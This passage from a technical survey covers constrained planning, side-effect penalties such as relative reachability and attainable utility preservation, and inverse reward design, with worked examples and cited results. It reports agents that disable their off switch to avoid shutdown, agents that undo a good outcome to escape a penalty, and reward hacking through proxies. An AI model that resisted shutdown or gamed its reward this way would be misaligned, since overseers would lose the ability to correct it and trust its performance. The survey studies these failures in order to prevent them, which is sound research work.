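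A Lagrange multiplier leads to the same mixture. Suppose the weight starts at zero and the step size is 0.05. Each trip on A exceeds the limit by 4 and raises the weight by 0.2, while each trip on C is 6 below the limit and lowers it by 0.3. After five trips on A the weight reaches 1. The planner then repeats a cycle of three trips on A and two on C, so the weight never settles. Ramirez and colleagues had the same difficulty with their quarter circle and had to damp the updates to make the algorithm settle on the right answer.

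The better limit depends on who bears the risk. If the general public bears it, the mixture injures no more people than B and costs a third less. If the passengers bear it, those on route A face a risk of 10 so that others can face none.

Roy's limits are also limits on averages. An agent that spent one trip in a hundred entirely in lava, and avoided lava on the rest, would meet the 99 per cent requirement.

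### Planning air missions under limits

Research on safe learning has long used limits on average cost. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still compare most methods on such robot-control tasks. It also cites SafeOR-Gym, a newer benchmark of business planning problems, where a method with Lagrange multipliers did best overall.

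Their own study tests whether a limit on the average is enough. Learning programs plan air strikes in a commercial wargame, choosing one plan per mission from 8,640 combinations, many of which amount to standing down. The reward for a mission is:

R = 0.40S + 0.35V − 0.10E − 0.08L − 0.05F + 0.02T

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | Share of the target value destroyed |
| V | Share of crewed aircraft that survive |
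| E | Share of the mission that crewed aircraft spend within range of air defences |
| L | Uncrewed aircraft lost, as a share of an allowance, up to 1 |
| F | Average share of fuel used by surviving crewed aircraft |
| T | 1 if the aircraft release their weapons on time, otherwise 0 |

A separate cost, C, records whether the mission broke a limit:

C = 1 if V < 0.90, or any surviving crewed aircraft lands with less than 15% of its fuel, or any crewed aircraft enters closed airspace; otherwise C = 0

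The reward alone would do little to prevent unsafe plans. Losing one of four crewed aircraft lowers it by 0.0875, which a plan could offset by destroying another 22 per cent of the target value. Landing with 14 per cent of the fuel instead of 16 changes the reward by at most 0.001, and it has no term for closed airspace.

Bagci and colleagues set the permitted rate of violations at 5 per cent and distinguish three ways to apply it:

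- Average over all missions: E[C] ≤ 0.05
- Average within every scenario z: E[C | z] ≤ 0.05
- Every plan a in every situation s: Pr(C = 1 | s, a) ≤ 0.05

A program that meets the limit for every plan also meets it in every scenario, and one that meets it in every scenario also meets it overall, but the reverse is not true in either case.

The team trained each program on 8,000 missions across five scenarios and repeated the training three times. They tested the plan that each program rated most probable on 200 new versions of every scenario. The fourth column gives the highest rate in any one scenario and training run.

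| Program | Reward | Missions that broke a limit | Worst scenario | Missions without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.686 | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Average limit, Lagrange multiplier | 0.581 | 0.4% | 5.0% | 26.7% |
| The same, with closed routes removed | 0.570 | 6.8% | 76.5% | 20.0% |
| Average limit, constrained policy optimisation | 0.497 | 1.7% | 17.0% | 54.6% |
| Limit in every scenario | 0.574 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 26.3% |
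| Always stand down | 0.340 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When no limits were set, three-quarters of the violations were flights through closed airspace, which had no term in the reward. The fuel limit made little difference, since the programs broke it in only 10 of 42,000 test missions.

Constrained policy optimisation checks the limit at each update instead of adjusting a penalty. In one training run, it broke a limit in 3.4 per cent of missions overall. This was within the limit set on the average, but all the violations came in one scenario, where the rate was 17 per cent, so the average would understate the risk to a crew flying that scenario.

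The program with a limit in every scenario uses five classifiers to predict the risk of each plan and rejects the plan if any prediction exceeds 5 per cent. Its results in the table are no better than those of the ordinary Lagrange multiplier, but it did better when the programs drew plans at random from their policies, as a tool would if it offered alternatives. The rate of violations then rose to 5.8 per cent with the multiplier, and to 31.5 per cent in its worst scenario, compared with 0.6 and 3.0 per cent with a limit in every scenario.

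The programs with limits were often too cautious. In two of the five scenarios, the five limited programs that learned successfully didn't attack in 23 of 30 cases. The program without limits found an effective plan with no violations in three of its six cases there, so good plans did exist. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a plan breaks a limit at most 5 per cent of the time takes 59 trials without a violation, and a program that retreats after each early failure may never complete that many. Its record looks the same as it would if no acceptable plan existed.

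In another case, the program with a limit in every scenario chose a plan that attacked in all 200 test missions, broke no limit and destroyed nothing. Bagci and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports violations should also report how often the program stood down and what it achieved, because otherwise a program that does nothing gets the best score.

### Choosing the quantity and the number

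Designers who limit the probability of injury also set a price per injury, though they may not notice. Suppose the drone operator from the first section limits the average probability of injury to 5 in a million per delivery. The cheapest way to comply is to mix the fast route and the safe one, and the Lagrange multiplier, which is the implied price, is about 168,000 dollars per injury. With a limit of 0.5 in a million, the drone flies the safe route half the time and doesn't fly the other half, and the multiplier is 15.5 million dollars. The tighter limit implies a price 92 times as high, though both limits sound strict. An operator who finds it easier to choose a limit than a penalty can still check whether the multiplier is a sensible price.

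Designers also need something measurable to set a limit on. Roy gives the example of an agent that should play a game entertainingly. Nobody can write a reliable test for that, and people disagree about what is entertaining. The designer has to use a measurable proxy instead, and an agent can exploit a poor one as easily under a limit as under a penalty. Some quantities have no natural limit. A drone should save energy, for example, but no particular level of use is unacceptable as long as the battery lasts. Ramirez and colleagues accept that an ordinary penalty suits such preferences better.

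Even when a limit applies to the right quantity, its value needs to be justified. Bagci and colleagues used 5 per cent for every program so that they could compare methods. That doesn't make 5 per cent an acceptable risk for a crew. If each mission has exactly a 5 per cent chance of a violation, a series of 20 independent missions has a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

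## Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Designers can set limits only on things they have thought of. A planner treats anything its cost function leaves out as having no cost, as the air-strike planner did with closed airspace. It will ruin something valuable to save a second or a cent. Nobody can list everything a machine might damage, so researchers have looked for a general penalty on changes that the task does not require.

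### What an incomplete list costs

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a machine optimises only some of the things people value. Its example is a content recommendation service whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each gets a score, and the total value is the sum of the four scores. Attention is scarce, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The service optimises only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

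Suppose it starts with a score of 1 for each listed attribute and 7 for each omitted one:

| Stage | Each listed attribute | Each omitted attribute | Score the service optimises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The service improves matters at first, then makes them worse than they were at the start, even though its own score rises throughout.

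Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This does limited harm in the example, because negative scores also use up the budget of 100, so the service gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. Their main theorem covers worlds where lowering one attribute always frees resources for the others. Suppose that pushing any attribute far enough always leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then optimising any incomplete objective eventually drives the total value below any given level.

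The theorem's assumptions are strong. Every attribute has to compete with every other for the same resources, and the machine has to keep optimising. A planner that stopped before the decline began would have done only good, and the theorem does not establish how soon that happens.

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any rise in the machine's score is a real gain. No gain is then possible in the example, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by also letting people revise the objective regularly. In each round, the machine raises the attribute most worth raising, lowers the one least worth keeping high, and leaves the rest unchanged. The service would first raise revenue and lower diversity until both scored 5, then do the same with engagement and well-being, reaching the best possible total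 of 20. But this requires a machine that can leave omitted attributes unchanged, which they call a difficult problem.

### Don't disturb, and put back

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to prevent side effects. It describes a hypothetical program that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without backing them up. The paper proposes two instructions to prevent this. *Dont-disturb* forbids any action that makes a condition false if it was true at the start. *Restore* lets the agent make the condition false as long as it is true again at the end.

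The instructions are strictly ranked, with the user's order in the middle. An agent refuses to free disk space if the only way is to break a *dont-disturb* rule, but it leaves a file uncompressed if the order requires that.

To protect the documents, a user could tell the agent not to disturb the condition "this file exists or has a copy on tape". When the planner considers deleting a file, it checks each effect of the deletion against the rule. If there is no copy, it can add a step that makes one, or drop the deletion and look for other ways to free space. The rule covers only new damage, so the agent does not have to repair anything that was already wrong when it started. An agent that does nothing therefore obeys every such rule, so any set of them is consistent.

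Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows everything relevant about its surroundings and is the only cause of change. They also left open how much an agent may use up for a legitimate purpose, such as how many eggs it may break to make an omelette. The user still has to think of backups before the agent deletes anything.

### Counting lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the list with a measure of the options an agent destroys. At each step, the agent receives:

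task reward − β × D

D = average over all states s of max(0, R(b, s) − R(c, s))

Here c is the current state, b is a baseline state, and β is the weight. R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It equals γᴺ, where N is the number of steps and γ is at most 1, or 0 if the agent can never get there. When γ is 1, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach from x and 0 for the rest.

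A robot and a box are in a room of 4 × 4 squares. The robot can push the box but not pull it. The box can be on any of the 16 squares and the robot on any of the other 15, which gives 240 states. Once the box is against a wall, the robot can slide it along the wall but can't get behind it to push it away. Once the box is in a corner, the robot can no longer move it.

| Position of the box | States still within reach | Share of all states lost |
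|---|---|---|
| One of the four middle squares | 240 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 60 | 0.75 |
| In a corner | 15 | 0.94 |

Now suppose the box is against a wall and in the robot's way. Pushing it left puts it in the corner, while pushing it right leaves it movable but takes two more steps. Compared with leaving the box alone, the push into the corner loses 45 of the 240 states, so D is about 0.19. If each step costs 1, the robot takes the longer way when β is above about 10.7.

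Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, and the agent pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward and λ is the weight on the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal i if it took action a now, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Suppose there are 16 auxiliary goals, each to have the box on a different square, and each is worth 1 however long it takes. Four goals are attainable while the box is against the wall, but only one is attainable after the robot pushes it into the corner. The penalty for the push is 3/4 of λ, so the robot takes the longer way when λ is above about 2.7.

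The difference arises because the two formulas divide by different quantities. In a room of 10 × 10 squares, the penalty for the same push would be 0.09 under relative reachability and 0.9 under AUP, although the box is equally stuck. A designer who had tuned β in the small room would have to double β.

Turner and colleagues' experiments used random auxiliary goals that assigned an arbitrary value to every state. This works because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. A broken machine in a factory makes it harder to produce almost any product, including whichever one the designer asks for next. Five random goals were enough in the test with a box.

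Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, as well as losses, to discourage it from preventing its own shutdown. An agent that expects someone to switch it off can pursue more goals if it prevents this, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

### Which world to compare with

Both measures need a baseline, and each of the obvious choices rewards some kind of bad behaviour.

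| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent blocks changes that other people or nature would make |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes a good result after collecting its reward |
| The state if the agent did nothing from now on | The agent ignores harm that would also happen if it stopped |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the starting-state problem with a sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and an agent has to cross the room. If the customer ate the sushi, the agent could never return to a state in which the dish exists, so it takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

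If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent leaves the sushi alone, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that will carry it over the edge. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward for the rescue, then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

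Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, because it penalises each change once. But some effects take time. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes its fall. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and compare that with what happens if it does nothing from the start of the step.

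Doing nothing can also be a bad default, because a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty measured against this default would not count coffee the agent spills in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, add that the agent might take its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive option. Following the road would be a better default, but the designer would then have to define a sensible default for every task.

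*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* proposes rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. That reward alone would give the agent a reason to save the sushi, so the method excludes every task that would be unachievable under a default policy such as doing nothing. A proof shows that this removes the incentive to interfere, but only where the result of every action is certain.

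### Tests in small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations on small grids. In the table, a score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it showed the failure that the grid tests for. "High" means close to 1. The relative reachability results use γ = 0.99.

| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box near a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, starting state | 0 | High | High |
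| Relative reachability, never acted | High | 0 | High |
| Relative reachability, nothing from now on | High | High | High |

In two of the three grids, an agent did well with no penalty but failed when given a penalty with the wrong baseline. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, scored 0 on the box with every baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

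These results are close to the best case. For each penalty and grid, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest true performance, a score that a designer with an incomplete cost function would not have. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

Turner and colleagues tested agents on five grids, including versions of the box and the vase. In the other three, an agent could bump into a person, disable its off switch, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. AUP with 30 random goals and the third baseline passed all five tests. An ordinary learner pushed the box into the corner, hit the person and disabled the switch. Relative reachability with the second baseline failed on the vase and the switch, but Turner and colleagues expect it to pass with their baseline and a penalty on gains. The baseline and the treatment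 of gains therefore seem to matter more than whether the designer counts states or goals.

### SafeLife

SafeLife is a much larger test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns points for building patterns on marked squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns are fragile and do not affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs them compared with a board it never touched.

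Wainwright and Eckersley tried a crude penalty of λ for every cell that differs from its starting state. The table gives results for removing red cells, averaged over 100 levels that each agent played ten times. Some boards had spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

| λ | Task done, no spawners | Green damage, no spawners | Task done, spawners | Green damage, spawners | Yellow disturbance |
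|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0.27 | 76% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.21 | 70% | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.19 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 49% | 0.12 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On still boards, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer but moderately reduced its performance. On boards with spawners, every new yellow cell counted against the agent, so it destroyed the yellow patterns to bring the board closer to its starting state, repeating the sushi problem on a larger scale. In a third task, where the agent only had to reach an exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64 to 6.7 per cent without reducing the damage.

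*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied AUP to SafeLife. The boards have billions of possible states, too many to assign each one a random value, so the researchers trained a small neural network to compress each view of the board into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. The table compares AUP with the same learning program without a penalty.

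| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% as many |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 111% as much | 39% as many |

The crude penalty led to less green damage than AUP on the second and third tasks, but also to less reward. With spawners, the agent usually earned no reward under the crude penalty. AUP lets an agent move a crate and put it back with little penalty, while the crude penalty applies to every displaced cell.

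The penalty unexpectedly raised the reward, and Turner and colleagues suspect that it acted as accidental reward shaping and helped the program learn. They can't explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, when more goals had helped in the small grids. In other runs of the first task, AUP caused just over half as many side effects as the ordinary program, rather than 28 per cent as many, so the results depend a good deal on which boards the agent gets. The researchers tested the agents on the same boards used for training.

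### Setting the weight of the penalty

A general penalty saves the designer from listing every harm, but someone must still choose its weight, λ. In the small grids, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could pursue no auxiliary goals. The penalty was then equal to λ, so the net reward was 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. In SafeLife, the default λ rose to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

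Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The agent stands still at first, which is fairly safe in settings where inaction is safe. The method works if the agent becomes useful before it becomes destructive, as it did in the box example.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP's penalty and automates the search for λ by adjusting it while the agent is running, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. As with the self-adjusting weights of the previous section, the designer chooses a rate instead of a weight. But somebody still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

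### Good changes and bad ones

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that penalties on deviation from a baseline may punish good side effects along with bad ones. AUP does this by design, since it penalises gains in attainable utility. It would penalise a cleaning robot that happened to free a jammed door.

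*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the third baseline but penalises only negative effects. This avoids penalising the robot at the door, but it can be dangerous. In the off-switch test, the agent disabled its switch when Turner and colleagues changed AUP to penalise only losses. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning those weights from human feedback. Inverse reward design, the subject of the next section, goes further and treats the whole stated objective as evidence of the intended one.

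It also matters whose options the agent preserves. A strong robot that shuts a heavy door can open it again, but a person behind the door may be trapped. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, argue that agents must explicitly consider their effects on others, and test this in small grid worlds. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, apply the idea to the kind of planner that Weld and Etzioni used, and define side effects by how they change other agents' ability to act.

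### Getting around the penalty

An agent can sometimes avoid most of the penalty by acting early. In the off-switch grid, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, worth 1 per step, with each later step worth 0.996 times the one before. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1 before scaling, although the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have lost it all 250.

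The remedy is again to simulate several steps of doing nothing. The version of AUP that did so left the switch alone, while the version without a model of its surroundings disabled it unless λ was above 1. The off switch is thus safe only if the agent can predict that doing nothing leads to shutdown. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent can affect distant parts of the world without being penalised if its own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals doesn't change.

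### A fixed allowance for avoiding side effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues let the user decide how much of the task to give up. They first described the method in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020). The planner puts the task first and side effects second, but with some slack, δ:

minimise N(π), subject to V(π) ≥ V* − δ

The agent chooses the policy π that minimises N, the expected penalty for side effects, while keeping its task performance V within a set slack of the best possible performance V*. Suppose a robot can push a box straight across a rug in 10 steps, which dirties the rug, or around it in 14. It goes around if the slack is at least 4 steps, and otherwise it crosses the rug. The user sets the slack and doesn't have to specify how many steps a given amount of dirt is worth.

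The software finds the smallest slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, once normally and once without the actions that cause side effects, and taking the difference. If the second problem has no solution, the user has to choose the slack. The planner then uses all of the slack, even if the last part of it reduces side effects very little.

The published rule for applying the slack is stricter than the formula above. It lets each action lose at most (1 − γ) × δ, where δ is the slack and γ is the discount on later steps. If γ is 0.95 and the slack is 4, the limit is 0.2 per action, and the first sideways step around the rug loses more. Taken literally, the rule would need a larger slack than the software calculates to allow that step.

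The agent doesn't know that dirt on a rug matters, so it has to learn the penalty from people or by exploring. In tests on grids of 15 × 15 squares, the agent learned the penalty from few examples when people corrected its actions. Asking people for feedback on 500 random actions also reduced side effects greatly. Demonstrations worked less well because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never went. When an agent can't learn, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that a person change the surroundings instead, for instance by moving the rug.

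They restrict the method to side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous, and the ranking makes this necessary. In another of their tests, driving slowly through a puddle to avoid splashing people adds 1 to the car's cost. Ignoring the discount, a slack of 3 lets the car slow down for three puddles, but it then splashes anyone standing at the fourth. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to teams, where actions that are harmless separately may cause damage in combination.

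### Agents that send emails and make payments

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies these ideas to language models that use software tools. It defines side effects so that an insurer can price them. An action counts if it changes something outside the agent compared with doing nothing, and if the agent alone can't undo the change within agreed limits on time and cost. Payments, emails and database writes count, but the model's internal reasoning does not. This definition combines the third baseline with reversibility, but it covers only the parts of the world that a contract names, such as ledgers and security permissions. Someone must therefore still write a list, though it is a list of things to protect rather than of every way to harm them.

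*RLVP* (2026) also gives up some generality. It penalises specific actions that a program can check, such as a destructive command or a call made before its precondition holds. It advises against penalising lack of progress. When the researchers trained agents on the penalty alone, every run ended with no successful tasks. They therefore keep the outcome reward as the main signal and add a credit for complying. Without that credit, agents learned more slowly and less stably.

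Avoiding an action is also easier to teach than asking about it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training tool-using agents on examples of what not to do. In test tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained agents learned to ask.

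## Inferring the intended cost function

A side-effect penalty compensates for an incomplete cost function by adding a general term to it. Another approach leaves the function unchanged, but the planner treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted and considers what else the designer might have meant. In some newer systems, a language model sets the weights or writes the whole function.

### The written cost function as evidence

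In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. Alice expects dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a function that favours short routes and dirt. Later the robot comes to a place with lava. The function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally will drive straight in.

Their method assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the settings they had in mind. In terms of costs instead of rewards, the probability that a designer whose true costs are c writes the function f is:

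P(f | c) = exp(−β × C(f, c)) / Σ exp(−β × C(g, c))

Here C(f, c) is the true cost of what the robot does in the designer's setting when it minimises f. The sum runs over every function g that the designer could have written. β measures the designer's skill: at zero the designer picks at random, and at a high value almost always picks the best function. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true costs:

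P(c | f) ∝ P(f | c) × P(c)

P(c) is the probability of c before anyone has seen f.

Suppose that in Alice's test yard the robot can go round on 6 squares of dirt or cut across 4 squares of grass. Dirt costs 1 per square. Alice writes a cost of 3 per square for grass, so the robot goes round. For simplicity, suppose also that the true cost of grass is either 3 or 1, with equal probability, that β is 1, and that her only alternative was a function that sends the robot across. If the true cost is 3, going round costs 6 and cutting across costs 12, so she would write her function with probability 0.998. If the true cost is 1, going round still costs 6 but cutting across costs 4, so the probability is 0.12. Observing her function therefore raises the probability that the true cost is 3 from 50 to 89 per cent.

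Now suppose a square of lava either costs 100 or is worth 100, again with equal probability. The yard has no lava, so Alice would have been equally likely to write her function in either case. The odds stay at 50:50 because evidence can reveal what people want only if it would have been different had they wanted something else.

Even a lava penalty that Alice did write has no effect on the inference unless one of her test settings had lava in it. The robot behaves the same way in the yard with or without the penalty, and the formula depends only on that behaviour.

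### Planning for the worst case

The robot avoids lava because of how it plans, not because it has inferred that lava is bad. Suppose the straight route at the new site has 4 squares of dirt and 1 of lava, while a detour has 9 squares of dirt. The two possible lava costs average to zero, so the straight route has an expected cost of 4, and a robot that minimises expected cost drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot compare worst-case costs, which are 104 for the straight route and 9 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

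Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that plans this way also avoids a pot of gold. If the unfamiliar squares are harmless paving that runs across the whole site, every route has a worst-case cost above 100. The robot then never sets off, unless failing to arrive costs more.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If designers measure every route relative to route Y, then Y scores zero whatever the true costs are, and the robot leaves Y only for a route that is better under every cost function it considers possible. Y thus acts as a default, much like the baseline in a side-effect penalty. The researchers tried three reference points, including the robot's starting position, which makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. The robot's average behaviour in the training setting worked best, perhaps because the test maps looked much like the training maps.

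The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. When the robot's sensors identified each terrain, the cautious robot avoided the lava far better than one that followed the written function literally. In another version, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about some squares, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. The literal robot went to those squares, while the cautious one went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

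Two harder versions had no signal for lava, only 50 raw measurements per square. The method still worked well when the written function used those measurements directly. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The researchers chose the written functions themselves or drew them at random, rather than having human designers write them.

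Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case over a much larger set of possibilities. They start with a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that designers consider acceptable. They assume only that the written and true rewards have a correlation of r in the situations that policy visits. The improvement in true reward over the reference policy is then at least:

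r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

G is the improvement in the written reward, and D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. Both rewards are measured in standard deviations. Suppose a new policy has G = 2 and D = 8. If r is 0.9, the policy improves the true reward by at least 0.93. If r is 0.3, it could lower the true reward by 1.31, so a cautious planner would reject it.

The value of r determines how bold the planner is, but Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and settled on 0.3 for a traffic simulation and 0.9 for insulin dosing. Their programs had better worst-case results than an earlier method and did about as well on the true reward. They note that planning for every possible reward can make a program too cautious. One remedy is to consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known quantities, but this helped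 less when the true reward depended on a quantity that had been left out.

### A separate function for each environment

Designers usually have to find one set of weights that works in every environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method that lets the designer write a separate function for each environment and then infers a common one. In a NASA workshop talk, *Cost Function Design for Planning in Robotic Systems*, Ratner (2018) suggested doing this for different kinds of terrain and weather.

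The method applies the formula for inverse reward design to each environment and multiplies the results:

P(c | f₁, …, f_N) ∝ P(f₁ | c) × … × P(f_N | c) × P(c)

Suppose that in one yard the robot can cross 5 squares of grass or go around on 10 squares of dirt, and Alice wants it to go around. Any grass cost above 2 achieves this, and she writes 10. In a second yard the robot can cross 2 squares of grass or go around on 10 squares of dirt, and she wants it to cross. Any grass cost below 5 works, and she writes 1. Neither 10, 1, nor their average of 5.5 works in both yards. But if Alice rarely makes mistakes, we can infer from the two functions together that the true cost is probably between 2 and 5.

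Thirty people recruited online set weights for a simulated robot on grids with different terrains, and 60 did so for a robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant used two methods: writing one function for all the environments and writing a separate function for each. Writing separate functions took 51.4 per cent less time on average, and participants rated it 84.6 per cent higher for ease of use. It also reduced regret, the amount by which the robot falls short of the best possible true reward, by 69.8 per cent in environments that the participants had not seen.

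In follow-up tests on the grids, the gains were smaller: the method reduced time by 25.7 per cent and regret by 43.6 per cent. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. When every environment contained all five, the participant had to balance them all at once anyway, and the two methods did about equally well. The time saving was clear with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

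The participants saw the correct trajectory and only had to find weights that produced it. The study therefore shows that when people already know what behavior they want, they can find weights for it more easily one environment at a time. Real designers also have to decide what they want. And because Ratner and colleagues plan with the average of the inferred costs, their robot would still drive into the lava in the earlier example.

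### Asking the designer for more

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses a flight-booking program to show how little one written function reveals about its designer's preferences. Alice adjusts the weights until the program picks the right flight, a non-stop one for 7 dollars. She dislikes overnight flights, but she forgets to penalise them because the program never wrongly picked one. Her function indicates which flight she liked best but almost nothing about how she would rank the others.

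Their system therefore has Alice choose between two reward functions, one of which would lead to buying a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. Her choice reveals a preference that her original function did not. The system selects questions by how informative their answers are likely to be. In tests with simulated users, even randomly chosen questions led to better decisions than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. But Mindermann and colleagues accept that no question about the training flights can reveal the weight of a feature that none of those flights has.

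He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, address this by choosing new environments. Their system finds a traffic scene in which the designer's possible intentions would lead to different driving, and the designer then writes a function that works there. In a study with 14 robotics experts, cars designed this way had fewer faults, such as collisions and leaving the road, than cars designed using scenes chosen at random or for heavy traffic. One of the most useful scenes was a nearly empty road with two other cars, on which the automated car crashed. The system can propose only scenes that its simulator can generate, so a person still has to anticipate hazards the simulator leaves out, such as lava.

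Inverse reward design has a further weakness when the behaviour is already bad in the designer's own setting. If nobody had noticed the cars stopped on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, the inference would have counted that as behaviour the designer wanted. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, avoid the assumption that the written function works well. They keep it but add a correction:

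corrected reward = written reward + g

The system learns g from judgments about which of two runs is better, one from the trained program and one from a reference policy. When a judgment contradicts the written reward, the system mainly lowers the score of the worse run instead of raising the score of the better one, because most known exploits involve rewards that are too generous. In tests on Pan and colleagues' simulations, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The judgments in these tests came from a formula based on the true reward, so the results do not show how well people would spot the faults.

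### Weights from a request in ordinary language

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system that lets a passenger change a car's cost function with a request such as "I'm feeling dizzy." OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini receives the request, a description of the traffic, the current weights and some example rules. One rule is to raise the weight on keeping speed and lower the weight on acceleration when the car needs to speed up quickly. The model returns a target speed and six whole-number weights. The range given in the prompt is 0 to 10, although the paper elsewhere gives it as 1 to 10.

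The software divides each of the six numbers by their average and multiplies the result by a scale that an expert tuned by hand. The model can't change one term, a very large penalty on trajectories whose predicted collision probability exceeds 5 per cent.

Before the new weights take effect, the passenger reads a plain-language description of the change and can accept or correct it, but never sees the weights. The table gives results for one simulated merge into traffic under each request.

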